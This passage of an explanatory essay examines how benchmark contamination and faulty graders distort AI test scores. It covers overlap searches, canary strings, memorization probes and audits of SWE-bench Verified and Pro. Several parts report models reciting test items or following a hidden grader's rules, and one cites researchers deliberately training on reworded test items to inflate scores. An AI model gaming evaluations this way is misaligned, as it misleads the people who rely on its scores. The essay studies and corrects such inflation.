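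They judged each measure by its "estimated performance gain", the model's score on the whole test minus its score on the items that the measure leaves unflagged. This is a sensible first step from showing that the model saw test items to estimating how much that raised its score, but it assumes that the flagged items are no easier than the others. They may well be easier, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from the programming site CodeForces were more likely to have a duplicate in training data. If so, a model with no memory of any of the problems would still do better on the flagged ones.

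The choice of n can also decide the result. *HRM-Text* (2026), a paper on a small language model, sorted test questions by how much of their text overlapped with the training data and checked whether the scores differed. For the larger of two versions of the model, scores on one reading benchmark differed significantly with 13-token runs but not with 20-token runs.

### Near-duplicate pictures

Other searches look for near-duplicates rather than exact copies. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched for them in CIFAR-10 and the related test CIFAR-100. They trained a network to describe each picture as a list of numbers, found the training picture closest to each test picture, and inspected the pairs by eye. Many pairs came from the same photograph, with the colours shifted or the frame moved slightly.

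About 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had duplicates, mostly in the training set and a few within the test set. These figures depend on what counts as a duplicate, and Recht and colleagues had put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%.

The networks made far fewer errors on test pictures that had a copy in the training set. ResNet-110, for example, got 26.1% of the CIFAR-100 test wrong overall but only 2.9% of these duplicates. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from the original source and retested six networks. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The best network's error rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 17.1% to 19.4%. The ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two networks swapped places on CIFAR-10.

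The formula above accounts for most of this. About 8.9% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures had a copy in the training set. If ResNet-110 would otherwise have got 29.2% of them wrong, its error rate on the cleaned test, the inflation should be 0.089 × (29.2 − 2.9), or about 2.3 points. The actual rise was 3.2 points. The difference may be because the replacement pictures were slightly harder and because Barz and Denzler also replaced the duplicates within the test set.

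Even when a vision test had copies of a tenth of its pictures in the training set, its scores were off by only about three points. The effect was smaller in other vision tests. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed near-duplicates from several test sets after training a large image network, and the results barely changed.

### Questions with a paraphrase in the training set

Duplicates distorted results far more in tests of factual question answering. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined 1,000 questions from each of three such tests. Annotators compared each question with up to 50 training questions that had a similar answer. Between 28% and 34% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, usually one that differed by a word or two. For example, one test includes the question "who plays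 max voice in a goofy movie", and its training set includes "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. FID and DPR look up Wikipedia articles before they answer, while T5-11B and BART answer from memory. The last system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Paraphrased in training | Question and answer both new |
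|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 51.4 | 71.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 0.8 |
| Copying the nearest answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 0.0 |

BART did no better than the program that copies answers, so its 26.5% score is almost no evidence that it can answer new questions. FID got about a third of the entirely new questions right, which it couldn't have done by copying from the training set. The fault in the test therefore undermines BART's result much more than FID's.

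The gaps between the columns overstate the inflation, though. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to appear somewhere in the training set, and the questions in the last column have rarer answers. Those questions would probably have been harder even if no model had been trained on the others.

### Paraphrases that escape the filters

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model would score higher after training on paraphrased test items that an overlap search would miss. They had a language model reword the items of three benchmarks and trained small models on the reworded items. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A coding model of the same size went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. A search for 10-token overlaps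 caught none of the reworded items they sampled.

These gains show what deliberate cheating could achieve. The MMLU models, for instance, were trained on the reworded test 16 times over. A web page that paraphrases a few questions, among trillions of words of training data, would raise scores much less.

Searching by meaning catches more test questions than searching by wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The searcher must then set a threshold for how similar two texts have to be to count as a match, and Yang and colleagues found none that suited every subject. A strict threshold worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, and a loose one flagged many algebra questions that merely looked alike. They got better results by using embeddings to pick candidates and having GPT-4 judge each pair.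 This method found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems (12.8% of the test) in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, so the overlap may not have been deliberate.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 and counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve a test item. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of their CodeForces problems. None of the published filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

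Searches of this kind are sensitive to small error rates in the judge. Spiesberger and colleagues checked up to 100 candidates per problem in each training dataset. With 100 candidates, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of non-duplicates will make 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of problems with no duplicate seem to have one. A second, stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged, which reduces this risk. The MBPP result is also safe from it, since about 40% of the closest matches counted as duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. It could be too high because of false matches, or too low because the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other.

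Searching the training data cannot settle what counts as contamination. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem about the ages of Diane, Alex and Allison that matches a test problem about Emil's family except for the names and numbers. They left it open whether this is contamination. A model that learned the method from the training problem and applied it to the test problem has done roughly what textbook exercises are meant to teach.

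### Marker strings

A test maker can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in a test's files. Each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, contains one, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. If a model can produce the string, it has almost certainly trained on text that contains it.

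A model that reproduces a test's canary string may have learned it from a paper or discussion that quotes the string, without seeing the test. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a benchmark with public items and an unpublished set, both carrying the same 28-character canary. If a model produces the canary although its developers never had access to the public files, the test makers will take this as a sign that the private set leaked. But the paper prints the canary, so they would first have to rule out the paper and everything that quotes it as sources. A separate, unpublished canary for the private set would avoid the problem.

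A model may fail to reproduce the marker even if the test was in its training data. Someone who copies the questions to another website will probably omit the marker, and a developer who wants to train on the test can delete it. The model may also have seen the marker too few times to reproduce it. The *AgentFairBench* check allows for partial memory by accepting strings that differ from the marker in a few characters.

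### Asking for the missing part

If the training data is secret, a researcher can show the model half of a test question and ask it for the rest. Auditors have also used memory probes on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. But a good language model can often guess how a sentence ends, and a model that trained on paraphrases won't complete the original wording. Yang and colleagues therefore don't treat a completed question as conclusive.

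Asking a model for something that skill alone wouldn't supply is more informative. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes an experiment in which commercial models had to fill in a wrong answer missing from a multiple-choice question. They often reproduced it exactly. A knowledgeable model can work out the correct option without having seen the test, but it is much less likely to guess the test author's wrong option, unless the options follow an obvious pattern.

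Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, removed the hint. They gave four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test file, in order, with their answers, and in one case reproduced the typo "examble". Across all runs, it wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek's base model wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval and less than 1% of the other two.

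This is about as strong as evidence of memorization gets, but it included a false alarm on WinoGrande. All four models reproduced 12–15% of it, including the two that had reproduced very little elsewhere. A model given one of WinoGrande's paired sentences can produce the other without having been trained on it. Finding no matches doesn't prove that the training data was clean either, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

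They then rescored the models, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. This method can't measure how much of the 16.6-point drop was inflation. On GSM8K, ERNIE fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it had reproduced 80.1% of the items, so the rule capped its score at 19.9%. It solved about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced and 92% of those it had. On HumanEval, it solved all six of the problems it had not reproduced.

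These figures don't rule out that ERNIE's score was inflated. If its training data included the whole file, it included the remaining problems too, and ERNIE may have memorized their answers without reproducing them verbatim. The experiment establishes exposure and memorization beyond reasonable doubt, but doesn't show how much they inflated the score.

Qin and colleagues also looked for signs that models had memorized hidden grading rules. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When they asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the model included the four vocal ranges that the hidden grader checks, although the task never mentions them. Choirs have standard ranges, so the model might have known these from general musical knowledge. In a related experiment that avoids this ambiguity, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited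 a task so that it contradicted a hidden grading rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

### The order of the questions

The chance of a false alarm is unknown for all these probes. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test whose chance of a false alarm can be calculated.

If a benchmark's makers shuffled its questions before publishing the file, the published order is arbitrary, and a model that has never seen the file should not tend to assign that order a higher probability than others. A model trained on the file may do so, because it was trained to predict question 2 right after question 1.

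To check, the researcher has the model calculate the probability of the whole file in its published order and again in m random orders. If k of the random orders turn out more probable than the published one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

The p-value is the chance that the published order would rank this high if the model had never seen the file. If two of 99 shuffles beat the published order, p = 3/100 = 0.03. If none beats it, p = 0.01, the lowest value 99 shuffles can give. For stronger evidence, Oren and colleagues cut the file into sections, measure how far the published order beats the average shuffle in each section, and use a standard statistical test to see whether the average advantage is above zero.

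The method was tested on a model trained with ten test sets deliberately mixed into its data. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

False alarms can occur if the published order wasn't random. The file may number its questions or group them by topic, and then any good model will assign a higher probability to the original order. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU had this problem. As a check, they ran a model trained only on medical papers, which could not have seen the tests, and excluded files that were flagged for that model or for one older than MMLU. They also ask test makers to shuffle their files and say they have done so.

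The method misses paraphrases, single copies, and questions that were scattered across the web or shuffled before training. It also needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many companies don't release.

When Oren and colleagues audited four public models, they found little sign of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. But across 28 results (four models on seven benchmarks, not counting MMLU), there is about a 3% chance that at least one would be that low by luck. Oren and colleagues treat the Mistral result as borderline.

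### How much exposure raises scores

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how much contamination inflates test scores. They deliberately mixed multiple-choice questions into the training data of small models and held back similar ones for comparison. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52% on the questions that were held back, 68% on those that appeared four times in its training data, and 95% on those that appeared 144 times.

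That model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, but most modern models train on far more. The advantage faded with more fresh text. A smaller model that trained on 15 times the rule-of-thumb amount had no detectable advantage on questions it had seen 12 times. In the larger OLMo-7B, seeing four copies of the questions raised scores by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after further ordinary training. Test questions seen early in training may therefore not inflate the final score at all.

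Forgetting may not be permanent, however. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones at the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A gap appeared only in the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Bordt and colleagues tested their models before those stages, so they could not have seen such a gap.

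The effect of contamination also depends on the test's format. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used competition mathematics problems that require a full written solution. Up to ten copies of the test in the training data hardly changed the scores, whereas about 100 copies raised them to the ceiling. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers removed the whole gain. But these models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no such problems without contamination. A larger model that already has some skill might learn more from the leaked solutions.

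Exposure to test questions late in training is a bigger problem. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples with one fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The first averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%. A third model, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.2%, so training on far more clean data led to higher scores than seeing the questions did.

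The formula at the start of this section assumes that exposure helps only on the exposed items. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. They wrote new versions of half the problems, mixed 500 of them into 10,000 training examples, and tested three models on the other half. At the end of training, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on those problems than models trained on clean data. In a separate experiment, training on texts that resembled MuSR items without being duplicates gave no such gain.

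If this is common, comparing "leaked" with "clean" items will underestimate inflation, because the clean items benefit as well. But the experiment used a high proportion of leaked material, with one training example in twenty written from the MuSR test. Part of Olmo's gain also came from the clean model getting worse as training went on. The effect varied by benchmark, and reworded puzzles did little or nothing to raise scores on ZebraLogic.

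A gain on unseen problems may not be inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" because scores on a related detective-story test mostly didn't improve. But Olmo scored close to chance on that test, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised HumanEval scores from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program. As with Cronbach and Meehl's coached pupils, whether the gain is inflation depends on whether the practice helped elsewhere.

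### Public and private tests

If leaks were the main reason that models pass tests, private tests should remain difficult for longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. Public benchmarks were not meaningfully more saturated than private ones. A benchmark's age and number of items were better predictors of saturation.

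But only 4 of the 60 tests were private. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and private tests would then look no better than public ones. The finding is therefore a poor reason to dismiss worries about leaks.

Their measure of saturation is also only loosely related to inflation. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise, so it depends mainly on whether the leading models have similar scores. If every developer trained on a leaked test, the scores would cluster near the top. If only one did, its model would pull ahead and the test would look less saturated.

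The count of 29 also depends on a cautious estimate of noise. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with 10,000 items as if it had 100, so that very large tests don't dominate. Such a test counts as highly saturated if its top five models score between 88% and 90%. That two-point gap is more than four times the expected noise when the calculation uses all 10,000 items.

### What the critic has to show

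A test maker who wants to replace leaked items needs to show only that they were in the training data, since the rule for passing doesn't change. A critic who wants to withdraw the pass must also show that the leak raised the score, and by enough that the system would have failed without it.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a model would have passed without the leaked items. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, a model scores 85% on a 100-item test, and 10 of the items leaked. Even if the model got all 10 right, it got 75 of the other 90 right, or 83%, so it still passes. If 40 items had leaked, it might have got only 45 of the other 60 right, or 75%, and the pass would be in doubt. This reasoning fails if the search missed some leaks, or if training on the leaked items also helped with the rest, as it did for MuSR.

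A developer is under more pressure to check a score when the model has memorized the test than when it was only exposed to it. Once a model has recited most of a test, nobody should rely on its score until someone has measured how much memorization inflated it. The developer is best placed to do that, by training a version of the model without the test in its data. Outsiders could test ERNIE's arithmetic with GSM1k, provided that GSM1k hasn't leaked as well. If ERNIE solved about 90% of those problems, its original result would still be credible, even though it can recite four fifths of the old test.

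## Audits of questions, answer keys and graders

A model can get the wrong grade on a problem it has never seen, because the question, the answer key or the grading program may be faulty. An audit looks for such faults by examining items one at a time. A grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, so

observed score = share really solved + share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected.

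An auditor who corrects only one of these two errors can make a score less accurate, because the errors may have been offsetting each other. The best-documented case is a family of coding tests that several groups have audited repeatedly, including a company whose own models were evaluated on them.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch. The grader then runs tests, hidden from the model, to check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else. The tests for the problem come from the programmer who originally fixed it, so a good patch that works differently may fail them.

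OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored one of its options. The hidden test requires the patch to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a severe fault. It kept 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new test, up from 16% on the original.

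This revision raised the models' scores, so we should ask whether OpenAI had removed unfair tasks or merely hard ones. OpenAI sorted the tasks by difficulty and found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports the claim that the discarded tasks were unfair. They weren't all impossible, though. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that survived the review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded ones, and OpenAI admitted that its filter was probably too strict.

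The review was also lopsided, because reviewers had to rate whether the tests would reject valid patches but could report tests that accept bad patches only in an optional comment.

### The tasks that o3 failed

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen six points in six months to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

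They found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together.
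- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or roughly 84%. The best model was already within three percentage points of that.

But models can pass some faulty tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

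This makes the 80.9% hard to interpret. If the model with that score passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, it solved about 97% of the sound ones. If it passed 31 of them, it solved only about 89% of the sound ones, and the test could still measure progress.

### Probing for memories of the tasks

OpenAI also looked for more direct evidence that models had memorized the tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to elicit details of the task from another model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash). Because GPT-5 had the answers, a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

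All three models tested had memorized some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login function. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task's description and its fix.

These results show that models had seen and memorized some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples rather than a count, and the probes don't measure how much memorization raised scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are better evidence of inflated scores, because a model could hardly have passed them without outside information. They account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Memorization could therefore explain the whole rise, but this isn't certain, because earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

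OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming. That conclusion goes further than OpenAI's evidence, which gave good reason to distrust small gains near the ceiling but did not show that the newer models were no better at programming.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a test from Scale AI with longer tasks. It had found fewer signs of memorization on Pro. It did not say whether it had audited Pro's hidden tests, although faulty tests were one of its two objections to Verified.

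OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026. By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as "~30%".

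Some broken tasks were unfair to models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one whose instructions call for a single space where the hidden test expects two. Others were too easy because their tests barely checked the requested feature. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

A system can pass a task that was judged broken. The best system's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Even if it passed all of the roughly 30 tasks that the agents considered too easy, that leaves about 26. The system may have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered the fix or found it online, or the reviewers may have misjudged some tasks.

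### Was OpenAI a sore loser?

OpenAI published this audit the day before it announced GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison noted that Sol had scored 64.6% on Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 80%. He wrote that this "may help explain" why OpenAI criticised the test when it did.

Sina's *双标?!* (2026), a Chinese news item whose title means "Double standard?!", relays another version of the charge, with complaints that OpenAI rejected the test right after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. The dates make it unlikely that Grok prompted the audit. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported Grok's launch on July 9, the day after OpenAI published its findings. Five engineers reviewing 286 tasks each makes 1,430 reviews, which nobody could have organised in a day or two. Grok could at most have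 influenced when OpenAI published. Fable 5 had been out for longer, so Willison's version is more plausible.

But others had already found faults in Pro. Within a day of OpenAI's February recommendation, an independent auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the hidden tests preserved a bug, so a correct patch would fail. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own announcement of GPT-5.5 in April included a warning about memorization next to the model's Pro score. In mid-June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's coding agent from 65 to 76 points, so OpenAI benefited, but an outside firm made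 the decision.

The best corroboration came from the makers of the test. In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) that it had repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of those needed changes only to the grading software or the container it runs in. The team recorded a fault in the instructions or the tests for 212 tasks (29% of the total), close to OpenAI's estimate. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a study from Purdue University, looked only for tests that were too strict and flagged 35% of Pro.

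| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks examined closely | Tasks judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI's engineers | The same 286 | 249 (34%) |
| Dan and colleagues, instructions and tests only | All 731 | 212 (29%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, overly strict tests only | All 731 | 258 (35%) |

The percentages are similar, but the audits may have picked out different tasks. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, which prevents outsiders from comparing the lists.

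Claude models still led OpenAI's on the repaired test. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, compared with 96.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 95.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was smaller than on the old version, where Sol had trailed Fable 5 by 15 points. The Claude model and the running conditions had also changed, so faulty tasks may explain only part of the narrowing.

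OpenAI may well have had a selfish reason to publish when it did, but anyone can check whether a hidden test demands two spaces. The motive is more relevant to what OpenAI left unexamined. Suppose a company's models take ten tests, each with faults in 30% of its tasks, and the company leads on five of them. If it audits only the other five, everything it reports will be true, but readers will get the impression that it loses on bad tests and wins on good ones. Correcting that impression requires auditing the five tests on which it leads, whereas rejecting the true findings would add another error.

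### Checking passes as well as failures

The same problem can occur within a single test. An auditor who looks only at failures can find right answers that the grader rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted, and so will find only faults that lower scores.

Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks. An auditor examines 100 of the 200 failures, finds that 40 were actually right, and extrapolates to all 200, which raises the score from 80% to 88%. If the auditor had also examined 100 passes, found that 10 were wrong, and extrapolated to all 800, the score would have gone back down to 80%.

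OpenAI's audit of Verified had this weakness, since it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. Its 59.4% figure also can't be applied to the other tasks. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models to check all 500 tasks. These judges were given the instructions and the tests, but not the results of the systems tested, and decided whether every reasonable, correct patch would pass. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. Overall, they flagged 23% of the tasks.

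To check whether the tests had rejected correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. The looser tests accepted 61% of them, which would add 7 to 12 points to each system's score. Some of those patches may still be wrong. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed.

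Lenient tests had distorted the scores at least as much. Aggarwal and Hu cite another project, SWE-ABS, which made Verified's tests stricter and found that about 20% of the accepted patches from the top 30 systems then failed. The top 30 systems averaged about 75%, based on Aggarwal and Hu's figures. Rejecting a fifth of their passes would lower this to 60%, and adding the patches that the original tests had wrongly rejected would raise it to between 66% and 72%. This estimate is rough because the two projects may have used different sets of 30 systems and the stricter tests could reject some good patches. Auditing only the failures would instead have raised the average to between 81% and 87%.

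An even-handed audit draws random samples from the passes and the failures of several systems, including the auditor's own, and scales each sample's result up to the group it came from. It should also include some items that nobody suspects, without telling the reviewers which ones. OpenAI's engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so we can't tell how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. Reviewers do raise false alarms. When engineers checked the 200 tasks flagged by two of the audits for Pro's second version, they rejected the complaints about 45 of them. In more than half of those 45, the complaint was that the instructions gave away the solution.

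Auditors can guard against false alarms by requiring proof of each defect. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding models. The auditors could call a test too strict only if they wrote a different correct patch that the test rejected, and too lenient only if they had a patch that the test accepted and an example on which that patch went wrong. They found overly strict tests in 1,091 tasks. Two AI models confirmed 963 of these cases and disagreed about the other 128.

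Anyone who replaces a faulty test should audit the replacement too. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, and *TestJack* (2026) found that the instructions for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks leave out a requirement. This fault differs slightly from the one OpenAI found in Pro. In the two tasks *TestJack* examines in detail, the official tests accepted every audited attempt, so the missing requirement did not lower their scores. Whether those attempts should have passed is a matter of interpretation.

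### Regrading old answers or collecting new ones

If fixing a fault changes only the answer key or the grader, an auditor can update the old scores by regrading the models' stored answers, but if the fix changes what the models read, they have to answer again.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, apply this distinction to nine benchmarks that ask models to follow written rules, such as tax instructions. They regraded stored answers from three models on three of them:

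| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax (right answers out of 300) | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| LegalBench SARA (right answers out of 96) | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA (score in %) | 58.6 → 58.6 | 52.3 → 47.9 | 58.0 → 47.2 |

The tax benchmark had errors in its answer key. On one line of the form, taxpayers must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the key kept the negative number. As a result, the key listed a refund of $387 in one case where the taxpayer owed $703.

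The SARA benchmark's grader deleted decimal points before comparing numbers, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Anyone who trusted those scores would have concluded that the models could hardly do the task.

On ConditionalQA, the grader skipped questions where a model gave no usable answer, so a model could raise its average by failing to answer. Counting those questions as wrong lowered two of the scores. Xiao and Cai report this correction alongside the two that raised scores, which is some evidence that they didn't choose corrections for their effect on the models. Regrading can tempt auditors to do so, because they can see which models gain before deciding which corrections to publish. It is safest to decide each correction from the rules and the question before looking at the new scores.

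Regrading can't recover an answer that a model got wrong because of a fault in the question. In another benchmark, about bankruptcy, some questions include incorrect intermediate calculations. Xiao and Cai amended 69 such questions and had the models answer them under three conditions. Haiku got 50 right with the faulty calculations, 68 with corrected ones and all 69 with none.

Some repairs also change the task. One question in LegalBench requires a tax-rate table that the benchmark left out. With the table supplied, a model no longer has to know the rates and only has to apply the rule. In an airline benchmark, several ways of allocating baggage satisfied the rules, and later researchers added an instruction to find the cheapest. Xiao and Cai regard this as an amended task, so an old score is a result on a different task rather than an incorrect version of the new score.

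Other faults have no clear repair. In PolicyGuardBench, where systems judge whether an action broke a policy, some identical questions have opposite answers in the key. Any system that answers consistently will be marked wrong on at least 61 of the 11,545 test questions, and nobody can tell from the questions alone which answers to change. An auditor can drop these questions, but should then report how many remain, because the new score covers a different set.

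In their coding audit, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, so they could regrade old patches. Dan and colleagues mostly kept the hidden tests and added missing requirements to the instructions, so the models had to try again. For example, one Pro task involves listing the applications on a Mac, and its hidden test expects the name "Sample" rather than "Sample.app". No system had solved the task until the instructions said to remove ".app", after which all five did.

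A looser test may accept bad patches, and a fuller instruction may give hints. To check their instructions, Dan and colleagues gave each edited version to an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution, and kept the edit only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This shows that a person can solve the task from the text. It doesn't show that the task is as hard as before, and Dan and colleagues had also removed 89 tasks and blocked internet access during the test, so the 99.4% on the new version can't be treated as a correction of any earlier score. Their procedure also doesn't prevent models from reproducing solutions they saw in training.

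### Wrong answers in the key

A new answer key can change both the scores and the apparent rate of progress. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's validation photographs and allowed more than one label for each, since a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse. Models generally scored higher with the new labels, but recent models' gains over earlier ones were smaller than with the old labels. Some of the apparent progress may have come from learning the quirks of the original labels.

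MMLU, the broad test of knowledge from the previous section, has wrong answers in its key too. For a corrected subset called MMLU-Redux, Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts check 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. They chose the questions at random, not just from those that models got wrong, so their estimate applies to the whole test. If all these errors make the right answer count as wrong, a perfect test-taker would score about 93.5%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) observed that models were already scoring over 90%, so a difference of a point or two between leading models was weak evidence that one knew more.

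Errors in an answer key can also help detect leaks, because a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen the key.

Wrong answer keys are a special problem for Humanity's Last Exam, because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose 3% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 70% of the other 970. The filter keeps 291 sound questions. It also keeps the 30 with a wrong key, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 9%. If the models had correctly answered 90% of the sound questions, it would be about 24%. Expert reviewers can remove some of these errors, but the set they review has a higher error rate than the original submissions.

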